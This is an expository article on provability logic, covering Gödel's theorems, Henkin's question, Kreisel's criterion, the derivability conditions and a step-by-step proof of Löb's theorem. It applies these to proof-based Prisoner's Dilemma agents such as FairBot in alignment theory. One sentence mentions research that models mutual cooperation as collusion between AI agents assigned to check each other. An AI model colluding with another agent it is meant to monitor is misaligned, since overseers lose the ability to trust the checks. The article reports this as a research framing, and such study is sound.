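# Henkin's question, Löb's theorem and Solovay's completeness theorem: the mathematics behind proof-based agents in alignment theory

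## Formal proof, self-reference and agents that read proofs

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It grew out of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has one clear meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge. In the 2010s, researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend, began using this logic to work out how programs behave when they act on proofs about other programs. The simplest case is a game between two such programs.

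The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Switching from C to D raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If both players follow that incentive, each gets 1, whereas each would get 2 if both played C. Only the order of the four payoffs matters, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) allows any numbers in that order.

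Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 2 each, and a designer who replaces one copy with any other program earns at most 1. But this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy, or translating it from C++ into Python, makes the two programs defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other never finish unless each sometimes acts without simulating. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes this fix.

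Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that rely on proof instead. Their FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates if and only if the other's cooperation is provable. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit that description, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one happens.

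Alignment researchers wanted exact answers about such programs because testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its designers, and because nobody had a satisfactory account of what makes a decision good when other actors predict it, as Soares and Fallenstein argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). Researchers also worried about a program that writes a smarter successor. The parent cannot check all of the successor's actions in advance unless it is already as smart, so it must reason about the successor in general terms. According to the abstract in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formal proof appeared to be the best available model of such reasoning, though real agents would probably not act on formal proofs alone.

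People disagreed from the start about how much this bears on real systems. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, argued for proof because a statistical test leaves some chance of disaster at every self-modification, and those chances add up, whereas a proof is as reliable as its axioms. He granted that the model was very far from a realistic AI, and compared it to describing perfect chess with infinite computing power before trying to build a chess computer. A commenter replied that there are so many ways to model a self-improving system that work on any single model would probably never matter. More recent work concerns nearer-term systems. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the competing programs, and Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in the dilemma as a model of collusion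 between AI agents whose job is to check one another.

### Turning programs and proofs into arithmetic

The default proof system in this literature is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and equality, plus the usual logical symbols. The axioms state that zero is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, give the recursive rules for addition and multiplication, and include induction for every formula of the language. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule such as modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B). The notation PA ⊢ A means "PA proves A".

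PA can express statements about programs even though its vocabulary doesn't mention them. For every computable function f, there is a formula that holds of x and y exactly when f(x) = y, and PA proves what the output is for each particular input. Once we assign each program a number, we can write "program X, given program Y, outputs C" as a sentence of arithmetic, [X(Y) = C]. If X halts on Y with output C, PA proves that sentence, with a proof that traces the computation.

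Barasz and colleagues define agents as formulas with one free variable. X cooperates with Y if the sentence obtained by substituting Y's Gödel number into X is true, and defects if it is false. This definition gives an outcome even where a program would run forever searching for a proof that does not exist, because the sentence is still either true or false.

Gödel introduced the method of coding formulas as numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2. The string "0=0" can then have the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the string. Lists of formulas can be coded the same way, and so can proofs, since they are lists of formulas. Any coding scheme works if a machine can compute the code from the string and the string from the code. The notation ⌜A⌝ stands for the numeral of A's code.

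Checking a proof is mechanical, so the relation "n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" is computable, and there is a formula Prf(x, y) for it. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* spells out what this gives: if n codes such a proof, PA proves Prf(n, m), and if n does not, PA proves ¬Prf(n, m). The standard formula for provability puts a quantifier in front:

Prov(x) := there is a y such that Prf(y, x).

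The abbreviation □A stands for Prov(⌜A⌝). It obscures the fact that the formula contains only A's code number, not A itself. □A is also easy to confuse with PA ⊢ A. As Levine explains, PA ⊢ A is a claim about PA, made from outside the system, while □A is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in a PA proof.

If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A, because the proof of A has some number n and PA proves Prf(n, ⌜A⌝). This is one of the three derivability conditions from which Löb's theorem follows. The corresponding claim for unprovable sentences fails. If A has no proof, PA proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) for each number n, but it may not prove ¬□A, which covers every n at once. Much of the odd behavior of proof-searching agents comes from this asymmetry.

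### Sentences and programs that refer to themselves

FairBot's rule mentions FairBot: the sentence it tries to prove is about how the opponent treats this very program. The tool that makes such definitions legitimate in arithmetic is the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that

PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

Such a ψ is a fixed point of F. To build it, let d be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence obtained by replacing x with θ's own code number. Computing d only requires manipulating strings, so d is computable and arithmetic can express it. Let β(x) be the formula F(d(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). By definition, ψ is F(d(⌜β⌝)), and d(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is the code of ψ. PA can verify this computation, so it proves that ψ is equivalent to F(⌜ψ⌝).

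Gödel's own example takes F(x) to be ¬Prov(x). Then β(x) expresses "the sentence with code d(x) has no proof in PA", and the sentence G := β(⌜β⌝) satisfies

PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

G is a long but ordinary statement that no number has a certain checkable property. It contains no "I", but people usually gloss it as "I am not provable" because it is provably equivalent to the statement that G has no proof.

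Programmers know the same trick as a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The programmer writes a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of the template, so that the filled template is the text of the entire program. Instead of printing that text, the program can pass it to a proof search. In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved the general result, known as the recursion theorem, that one can write any program as though its own source code were among its inputs.

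The lemma reached its general form gradually. Smorynski (1981), in *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, found only one instance of it in Gödel's 1931 paper. He credited the version for sentences to Barkley Rosser in 1939, a first version with free variables to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Solomon Feferman in 1960, and the fully general statement to Richard Montague in 1962. Critch instead credits the version for sentences to Rudolf Carnap in 1934. Free variables matter for agents that stop searching at some proof length k, because one argument has to cover every k. Critch proves a form of the lemma for this purpose.

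### What PA leaves unproved

Suppose PA proved G. Then it would also prove □G, by checking the proof, and ¬□G, by the equivalence. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G amounts to exactly that, G is true. PA does not refute G either, provided that PA proves no false statement of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". PA therefore leaves some sentence undecided, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem also holds for any consistent extension of PA whose axioms a machine can recognize. In 1936 Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone rules out both a proof and a refutation.

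The second theorem concerns a sentence with no self-reference. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as ¬(0 = 0). Then □⊥ expresses that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove ¬□⊥. The argument about G can be formalized in PA, which yields PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would therefore prove ¬□G and hence G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. PA also proves that G and ¬□⊥ are equivalent, so G is an indirect statement of PA's consistency.

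### Consistent but wrong

A sentence is true if it holds of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and provable if some proof ends with it. G is true but unprovable. A theory is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since ⊥ is false, but some consistent theories are not sound.

We can extend PA to a theory T by adding the axiom □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is T, because a contradiction in T would give a PA proof of ¬□⊥, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The new axiom is then false, since it states that some number codes a PA proof of ⊥, and no number does. For each particular number, T proves that the number is not such a code, but no finite proof can combine all these results to contradict the claim that a code exists. T also proves its own inconsistency, because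 any PA proof is a T proof.

This difference can make an agent lose points. Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because then any opponent that provably cooperates does cooperate. (Levine makes a weaker assumption, that PA proves nothing false about the programs' outputs.) A FairBot that searches for proofs in T instead can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates exactly if PA proves ⊥. This opponent defects against everyone, but T proves that it cooperates. The agent therefore cooperates and gets 0 while the opponent gets 3, even though T is consistent.

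### The ladder of consistency statements

If PA is sound, then adding ¬□⊥ to it gives another sound theory, called PA+1. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA+1 does not prove its own consistency either, and adding the statement that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2. In general, PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the statement that PA+n is consistent.

These statements have a simple form in terms of □. PA+1, which adds the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA, is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥. The sentence □□⊥ expresses this, so the axiom that takes PA+1 to PA+2 is its negation, ¬□□⊥. The next axiom is ¬□□□⊥, and each later one has one more box.

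DefectBot, the program that always defects, shows why anyone analyzing agents would need a higher rung. PA proves that DefectBot defects. Does PA prove that there is no PA proof of DefectBot cooperating? Such a proof, next to the proof that it defects, would give a contradiction, and from a contradiction everything follows, so

PA ⊢ □[DefectBot(X) = C] ↔ □⊥.

Proving that no such proof exists therefore means proving ¬□⊥, which PA cannot do and PA+1 does in one step. So FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 proves this but PA does not. A third agent that looks only for PA proofs will never establish how FairBot treats DefectBot.

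For some agents, no PA+n decides what they do. Barasz and colleagues give the example of an agent defined to cooperate exactly if PA+ω, the theory that combines all the PA+n, is consistent.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that even the outcomes of single games between mutually transparent agents remain counterintuitive and poorly understood. For an agent that acts by searching for proofs, the task is to find out what it does and which theorems the answer uses. For some agents, the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem are enough, while for others the answer also depends on the soundness of PA or on an axiom from higher up the ladder.

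## Choosing a formula that expresses provability: Henkin's question and Kreisel's answer

Gödel's sentence G is provably equivalent to its own unprovability. In the June 1952 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Leon Henkin asked about the sentence we get by dropping the negation. He wrote that one can construct, for any standard formal system strong enough for elementary number theory, a formula with Gödel number q which expresses that the formula with Gödel number q is provable. He asked whether this formula is provable in the system or independent, meaning neither provable nor refutable.

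The informal argument that settles G does not settle Henkin's sentence, because both outcomes are coherent. If the sentence is provable, what it expresses is true. If it is not provable, what it expresses is false, and a sound system would not prove it. Similarly, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit two FairBots.

### What Henkin left out of the question

Later authors usually describe Henkin's problem as the question whether the sentence asserting its own provability is provable. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), compare this description with what Henkin wrote. He did not ask about every fixed point of provability, that is, every sentence η such that PA ⊢ η ↔ □η. Some fixed points are trivial. For example, PA proves 0 = 0 and therefore also □(0 = 0), so it proves that the two are equivalent. This makes 0 = 0 a fixed point, although it is not about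 proofs and is obviously provable.

Henkin did not offer "refutable" as a possible answer, and Halbach and Visser think he had probably ruled it out already. Call his sentence H and suppose PA ⊢ ¬H. Since PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, it follows that PA ⊢ ¬□H. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including H, and PA can prove this, so PA ⊢ ¬□H → ¬□⊥. PA would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent. This argument assumes that the formula abbreviated by □ has some ordinary properties of provability. If the formula lacks them, H can be refutable.

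### Why the answer might have varied

In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, Halbach (2021) divides the construction of such a sentence into three steps: fix a coding, pick a formula that expresses the property under that coding, and build a sentence that ascribes the property to itself. Each step allows many choices. For instance, one can code formulas as strings or as trees, and set up the proof system in many ways. Each combination of choices produces a different sentence, and in 1952 there was no reason to expect these sentences to be all provable or all independent.

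For many properties, whether PA proves a sentence that ascribes the property to itself depends on how sentences are coded. One example is a sentence stating that its own code number is even. If "0=0" has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, every string has an even code, so PA proves the sentence. If the coding starts from the prime 3 instead, "0=0" has the code 3¹ × 5² × 7¹ = 525, every code is odd, and PA refutes the corresponding sentence. The answer can also vary for properties closer to provability. Halbach and Visser give the example of a sentence that states its own truth, where "truth" covers only sentences of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". Whether that sentence is provable, refutable or independent depends on the coding and the method of self-reference, among other things. They suspect that Henkin's original problem, which has the same answer for all reasonable choices,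 is the exception among problems of this kind.

### Kreisel's test and two formulas that pass it

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to "express" provability, and he put the word in quotation marks. His criterion, stated here for PA, is that a formula P(x) expresses provability if, for every sentence A,

PA ⊢ P(⌜A⌝) if and only if PA ⊢ A.

If PA is sound, the standard formula Prov meets the condition that PA proves □A exactly when it proves A. When PA proves A, it also proves □A, because a proof of A can be checked within PA. Conversely, when PA proves □A, soundness implies that □A is true, so A has a proof in PA.

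The standard provability formula for an unsound theory can fail Kreisel's test. One example is the theory T that adds the false axiom □⊥ to PA. T is consistent, but it proves "⊥ is provable in T" without proving ⊥. Halbach and Visser consider the test counterintuitive both for this reason and because some formulas pass it that hardly anyone would accept as expressing provability.

Kreisel used two formulas of that kind. His own versions were complicated, and the simpler ones below come from Henkin, who refereed Kreisel's paper according to Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*. Both rely on a detail of the diagonal lemma. The sentence it builds for a formula F(x) has the form F(t), where t is a term that names the code of F(t) itself. (The term contains a symbol for the substitution function d, which we can add to the language of PA without harm.)

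For the provable example, apply the lemma to the formula "x = x ∨ Prov(x)". This gives a term s such that

PA ⊢ s = ⌜s = s ∨ Prov(s)⌝.

Now keep s fixed and define a new formula:

Plus(x) := x = s ∨ Prov(x).

Substituting s for x gives Plus(s), the sentence "s = s ∨ Prov(s)". Its code is the number that s names, so Plus(s) applies Plus to its own code, as Henkin's description requires. Plus(x) means "x is the sentence Plus(s), or x is provable". Since s = s is a law of logic, PA proves Plus(s).

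For the refutable example, apply the lemma to "x ≠ x ∧ Prov(x)" to get a term t such that

PA ⊢ t = ⌜t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t)⌝,

and define

Minus(x) := x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x).

Then Minus(t) is the sentence "t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t)", and t again names its code. Minus(x) means "x is not this sentence, and x is provable". Logic alone refutes t ≠ t, so PA proves ¬Minus(t).

Plus passes Kreisel's test. If A is any sentence other than Plus(s), PA proves that A's code differs from s, so it also proves that Plus(⌜A⌝) is equivalent to □A. PA therefore proves Plus(⌜A⌝) exactly when it proves A. In the remaining case, where A is Plus(s) itself, PA proves both A and Plus(⌜A⌝), because the two make the same claim with different names for the code.

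The check for Minus is similar. For any sentence A other than Minus(t), PA proves that Minus(⌜A⌝) is equivalent to □A. PA refutes both Minus(t) and the claim that Minus holds of its code, so if PA is consistent, it proves neither. Both formulas therefore hold of exactly the provable sentences, because the sentence Plus adds is provable anyway and the sentence Minus removes was never provable. By Kreisel's criterion, some Henkin sentences are provable and others are refutable.

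Halbach points out that the choice of formula is only part of the explanation. If we apply the usual diagonal construction directly to Minus, we get a different term u, and Minus(u) is provable. Minus excludes only Minus(t), so Minus(u) is equivalent to its own provability in the standard sense, and Löb's theorem applies to it. Minus therefore has both a refutable Henkin sentence and a provable one. Better examples still support Kreisel's conclusion. Visser constructed a formula that passes the test and whose Henkin sentence is refutable even under the usual diagonal construction, and Picollo constructed one whose Henkin sentence is independent.

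Changing only the coding can even produce a refutable Henkin sentence. Grabmayr and colleagues start with a coding that uses only even numbers. They also choose a standard formula Prov for which PA proves that no theorem is coded by 1, by 3, or by any other given odd number. They then pick a suitable odd number m and make it the code of the sentence Prov(m). Under the new coding this sentence ascribes provability to itself, and PA refutes it. They call such cases "accidental" because the self-reference comes from a trick that works for one formula or one coding rather than from a general method.

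### Henkin's objection and Löb's conditions

Henkin reviewed Kreisel's paper in 1954 and rejected the examples. He wrote that Plus(a) expresses the proposition that a is provable or equal to a certain number q. This differs from the proposition that a is provable, even though the two hold of the same sentences. The direct way to express provability is to write that some number codes a proof of a, and Kreisel's methods did not show what happens with that formula. Henkin thought that a clear account of what a formula expresses would need its own axioms, perhaps along the lines of Alonzo Church's work on sense and denotation. Halbach and Visser report that nobody produced such an account.

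Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, also began by observing that Kreisel had left the standard formula open. He did not try to define "expresses". Instead he listed properties that the standard formula has and derived the answer from them. His paper lists five, but the proof needs only three, which logicians now call the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. Provable sentences are provably provable.
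- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Provability respects modus ponens, and PA proves that it does.
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □A → □□A. PA proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

*A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi 2019) traces D1 and D2 to the 1939 textbook of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and D3 to Löb. D1 is one half of Kreisel's criterion, so every formula that meets the criterion satisfies D1. D2 holds for the standard formula because PA can verify that joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA. Checking a proof is a finite computation, and PA proves that whenever such a check succeeds, there is a PA proof that it succeeds.

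Minus fails D2. Write K for Minus(t), and suppose that D2 did hold for Minus. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves ⊥ → K. This implication is a different sentence from K, so PA also proves Minus(⌜⊥ → K⌝). D2 would then give

PA ⊢ Minus(⌜⊥⌝) → Minus(⌜K⌝).

PA refutes Minus(⌜K⌝), so if D2 held for Minus, PA would refute Minus(⌜⊥⌝) too. But ⊥ is not the sentence that Minus excludes, so Minus(⌜⊥⌝) is equivalent to □⊥, and PA would prove its own consistency. D2 fails because K follows from a contradiction, as every sentence does, but Minus excludes K even if PA is inconsistent. D1 and D3 hold for Minus.

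The formula Plus satisfies all three conditions. PA proves Plus(s), so by D1 for the standard formula it also proves Prov(s). PA therefore proves that Plus and Prov hold of exactly the same numbers. Henkin's objection applies to both Plus and Minus, since both express the wrong proposition, but only Minus lacks a property that Löb's argument uses.

### Why Löb could manage with less than Kreisel

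Kreisel claimed that the answer to Henkin's question depends on which formula is used to express provability. To show this, he needed at least two formulas that express provability and give different answers, so passing his test had to be sufficient for expressing provability. His argument would still have worked if the test had rejected some formulas that express provability. Henkin objected that the test is not sufficient. If he is right, the examples do not establish Kreisel's claim.

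Löb claimed that the answer is always yes, so he only needed every formula that expresses provability to satisfy his conditions. Other formulas can satisfy them too without affecting his argument. For example, PA proves every instance of x = x, so this formula satisfies all three conditions, but it does not express provability. Its Henkin sentence has the form t = t, which is provable, in line with Löb's answer. To dispute that answer, one must find a formula that fails one of the conditions and argue that it still expresses provability.

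Visser (2018) gives examples in *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* showing that neither criterion implies the other. The formula x = x satisfies Löb's conditions but fails Kreisel's test. The formula "x is provable and x is not ⊥" passes Kreisel's test but fails D2, and it makes consistency trivial to prove.

### Rosser and Feferman provability

Minus is an artificial formula, but logicians have also introduced formulas for serious purposes that have the right extension and fail a derivability condition. One comes from Rosser's 1936 improvement of the first incompleteness theorem:

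R(x) := there is a y such that y codes a proof of x, and no z ≤ y codes a proof of the negation of x.

A program could test this by going through all proofs in order and stopping at the first proof of either x or its negation. If PA is consistent, it never proves both, so the extra clause excludes nothing and R holds of exactly the provable sentences.

PA nevertheless proves ¬R(⌜⊥⌝), which expresses that ⊥ is not Rosser-provable. The sentence ¬⊥ has a proof with some number m. A proof of ⊥ could count for R only if its number were smaller than m, and PA can check each of those finitely many numbers and verify that none codes a proof of ⊥. The second incompleteness theorem therefore fails for R. Since that theorem follows from the three derivability conditions, and R satisfies D1, it cannot satisfy both D2 and D3. Whether D2, D3 or both fail depends on how we code and order proofs. Kurahashi's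 *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) surveys orderings for which D2 holds, others for which D3 holds, and others for which neither does.

Henkin's question has no single answer for Rosser provability. Both 0 = 0 and ⊥ are fixed points of R, because PA proves R(⌜0 = 0⌝) and refutes R(⌜⊥⌝). According to *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020), Kurahashi showed that some standard ways of formalizing "y codes a proof of x", but not all, give Rosser formulas that also have independent fixed points. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay had found a similar dependence in 1979, when they studied whether all fixed points of ¬R are provably equivalent. Halbach and Visser recall that Kreisel never found that work convincing. Löb's conditions had superseded Kreisel's own answer to Henkin, that it depends on the formula, and he hoped that another natural condition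 was missing here too.

Solomon Feferman's 1960 formula changes the description of the axioms but keeps the same notion of proof. With the axioms of PA listed in order, Feferman provability counts an axiom only if it belongs to some consistent initial part of the list. Every axiom qualifies, because PA is consistent. PA also proves that each particular axiom qualifies, because it can prove the consistency of any finite part of its axioms, though not of all of them together. The formula therefore passes Kreisel's test.

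PA also proves that the selected axioms are consistent, because a proof of ⊥ would use only finitely many of them, and these would all lie in one initial part of the list, which is consistent by the selection rule. Since D1 and D2 hold, D3 must fail. The argument for D3 relied on the fact that a finite computation can confirm provability. Confirming Feferman-provability also requires knowing that some set of axioms never leads to a contradiction, which no finite computation can establish in general. Visser showed that this formula has infinitely many Henkin sentences, no two of them provably equivalent.

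The table below compares the formulas, all of which satisfy D1. Its last column describes the sentences A for which PA proves A ↔ P(⌜A⌝).

| P(x) | Kreisel's test | D2 | D3 | PA proves ¬P(⌜⊥⌝) | Fixed points of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prov(x) | passes | yes | yes | no | all provable |
| Plus(x) | passes | yes | yes | no | all provable |
| Minus(x) | passes | no | yes | no | all provable except Minus(t), which is refutable |
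| Rosser | passes | not together with D3 | not together with D2 | yes | some provable, some refutable, sometimes some independent |
| Feferman | passes | yes | no | yes | infinitely many that are not equivalent |
| x = x | fails | yes | yes | no | all provable |

### An agent that skips one sentence

The difference between Prov and Minus can change what a program does. Suppose a programmer writes a variant of FairBot called MinusBot, whose proof search skips exactly one sentence, [MinusBot(MinusBot) = C]. For every opponent X,

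MinusBot(X) = C if and only if X is not MinusBot and □[X(MinusBot) = C].

When MinusBot plays against an exact copy of itself, its proof search skips the sentence it needs to prove. It finds no proof, so both copies defect and earn 1 each. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate and earn 2 each.

PA proves from the program's code that MinusBot defects against its copy, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove that MinusBot cooperates, which is the sentence the search skips. The restriction therefore removes no provable sentence from the results, just as Minus removes no provable sentence from the extension of Prov, so testing the search on every sentence would reveal no errors. But deleting the restriction produces a different program, FairBot, and the corresponding sentence about FairBot is provable.

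Adding a comment to one of the two copies also restores cooperation. The programs now have different source code, so neither skips the sentence it needs and, by Löb's theorem, both cooperate again. Two copies of CliqueBot, however, stop cooperating if a comment is added to one of them.

### What "expressing" provability still leaves open

Logicians largely stopped asking what it means for a formula to express provability after Löb showed that they could answer Henkin's question without settling this. They still study the conditions themselves. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) lists open problems about whether a theory can prove that ⊥ is unprovable when its provability formula satisfies certain other combinations of conditions.

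Consistency raises the same difficulty as provability. It can be formalized as "⊥ is not provable", as "no sentence is provable together with its negation", or, as Gödel did in 1931, as "some formula is not provable". These are equivalent for the standard provability formula, but Kurahashi shows in his note on derivability conditions that they need not be equivalent for others. D1, D2 and D3 guarantee that a consistent theory does not prove the version with ⊥, but they do not guarantee this for Gödel's version.

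Halbach and Visser think the question of what it means for a formula to express provability still matters philosophically. People say that PA does not prove its own consistency, but it is unclear whether this is literally true or a loose way of reporting a theorem about one particular formula. An arithmetical formula is primarily about numbers, and it is about proofs only relative to a chosen coding. Perhaps an answer requires a general theory of content, as Henkin believed. Or it may be enough to describe how people ordinarily use formulas about numbers to talk about sentences once they have agreed on coding conventions. Halbach and Visser are hopeful because both the good formulas and the deviant ones can be inspected in full detail, although there is still no analysis of what makes the good ones good.

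## Proving Löb's theorem and checking what each step assumes

Löb's theorem states that, for every sentence A,

if PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

The converse is trivial, because if PA proves A, it also proves that □A implies A. So PA proves "if A is provable, then A" for exactly the sentences A that it proves.

This is surprising because every sentence of the form □A → A is true if PA is sound, yet PA proves only the trivial cases, where it also proves A. If A has no proof, the implication holds because □A is false, and if A has a proof, it holds because A is true. Gödel's sentence G gives a case that PA cannot prove if it is consistent. PA proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it also proves that □G → G is equivalent to □G → ¬□G, which is equivalent to ¬□G and therefore to G. PA can therefore prove □G → G only if it can prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

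The argument that □A → A is always true relies on the soundness of PA, which is not one of PA's axioms. Given an actual proof of A, we can repeat it in PA. But the assumption □A means only that some number codes a proof of A, without specifying which. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, points out that proving □A → A amounts to proving A with □A as an extra premise, and that the derivability conditions give no way to derive A from that premise.

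### The proof in twelve lines

The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Prov(x) → A, gives a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable then A".

Suppose L has a proof. Then PA proves □L → A, by the equivalence, and it proves □L, by checking the proof of L. So PA proves A. This argument, made outside PA, shows that A is provable if L is. The derivability conditions let us formalize it in PA, so PA ⊢ □L → □A. If PA also proves □A → A, then it proves □L → A. This is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and by the first argument A is too.

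The table gives the full proof from the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, with L in place of the textbook's S. PA proves every sentence in the middle column.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | D1 applied to 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | from 3 by D2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □A) | from 4 by D2 |
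| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □A | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □A → A | hypothesis of the theorem |
| 9 | □L → A | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | D1 applied to 10 |
| 12 | A | from 9 and 11 |

The hypothesis enters only at line 8, so lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence A.

Lines 3 and 11 apply D1 to sentences that PA has already proved. D1 does not apply to a sentence we have only assumed. If it did, we could assume any A, infer □A, and conclude that PA ⊢ A → □A. For G this would give G → □G. Since PA also proves G → ¬□G, it would refute G and hence prove □G. By D1 it would also prove □¬G, and by D2 it would then prove □⊥, which means PA would prove its own inconsistency.

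No line of the proof assumes that PA is sound or even consistent. Textbooks sometimes list consistency as a hypothesis, but the theorem holds trivially for an inconsistent theory, which proves every A. The theorem also holds for the unsound theory T that adds □⊥ to PA, provided that □ in the theorem stands for provability in T.

### Henkin's sentence, the referee and a paradox

Henkin's sentence H satisfies PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. In particular, PA ⊢ □H → H, so PA ⊢ H by Löb's theorem. This argument uses only that direction of the equivalence and doesn't depend on how H was constructed. The sentence "FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself" is also equivalent to its own provability, so PA proves it.

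Löb presented this work at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam. In an earlier version of the paper, he applied the method only to Henkin's problem. In a footnote to the published version, he credits the referee with suggesting the general theorem, which made the answer to Henkin's question a corollary. Halbach and Visser report that Visser asked Kreisel who the referee was, and Kreisel replied that of course it must have been Henkin. Henkin later confirmed this to Visser.

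At the referee's suggestion, Löb also showed that his method produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence ..." Suppose B is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and since B is true, so is A. So if B is true then A is true, which is what B states. B is therefore true, and so A is true, whatever A is. Löb noted that the argument never uses the word "not", so it can also test for inconsistency in formal systems that have no negation symbol. Haskell Curry had found a similar argument, and philosophers now call the paradox Curry's paradox.

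PA avoids the paradox because L is about provability, not truth. Everyone accepts "if A is true then A" for every sentence A, but PA does not prove "if A is provable then A" for every A, so line 8 has to be a hypothesis. Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) that held of exactly the true sentences. We could then run the proof with True replacing Prov and "is true" replacing "PA proves". Line 8 would hold for every A, so every sentence, including ⊥, would be true. Hence no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. This is a theorem of Alfred Tarski, and Bailitis points out that Löb's reasoning yields it.

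### Löb's five conditions and the modern three

Löb stated his conditions for a system of Hilbert and Bernays. In the notation used here, they are:

| Löb's number | Condition | Modern name |
|---|---|---|
| I | PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | D2 |
| II | If B is derivable from A, then PA ⊢ □A → □B | none |
| III | PA ⊢ f(x) = 0 → □(f(x) = 0), for every recursive term f | none |
| IV | If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A | D1 |
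| V | PA ⊢ □A → □□A | D3 |

In condition III, the box applies to the sentence obtained by replacing x with the numeral for its value. Hilbert and Bernays had already established I to IV for the standard formula. Löb added V and derived it from II and III. Suppose f(x) = 0 for some x. By III, this particular instance is provable. The statement that some number has this property follows from the instance, so by II it is provable too. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves

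(there is an x such that f(x) = 0) → □(there is an x such that f(x) = 0).

The sentence □A has this form, since it states that some number passes a mechanical check. Putting □A on both sides gives V.

After this, Löb's proof of the theorem uses only I, IV and V. For sentences, condition II follows from D1 and D2, so the modern list omits only III, which concerns formulas with free variables and is awkward to work with.

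The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the 1955 paper with the list of three conditions and the formalized version of the theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. The paper lists five conditions and states only the theorem and its corollary about Henkin's sentence.

### Gödel's second theorem from Löb's, and back

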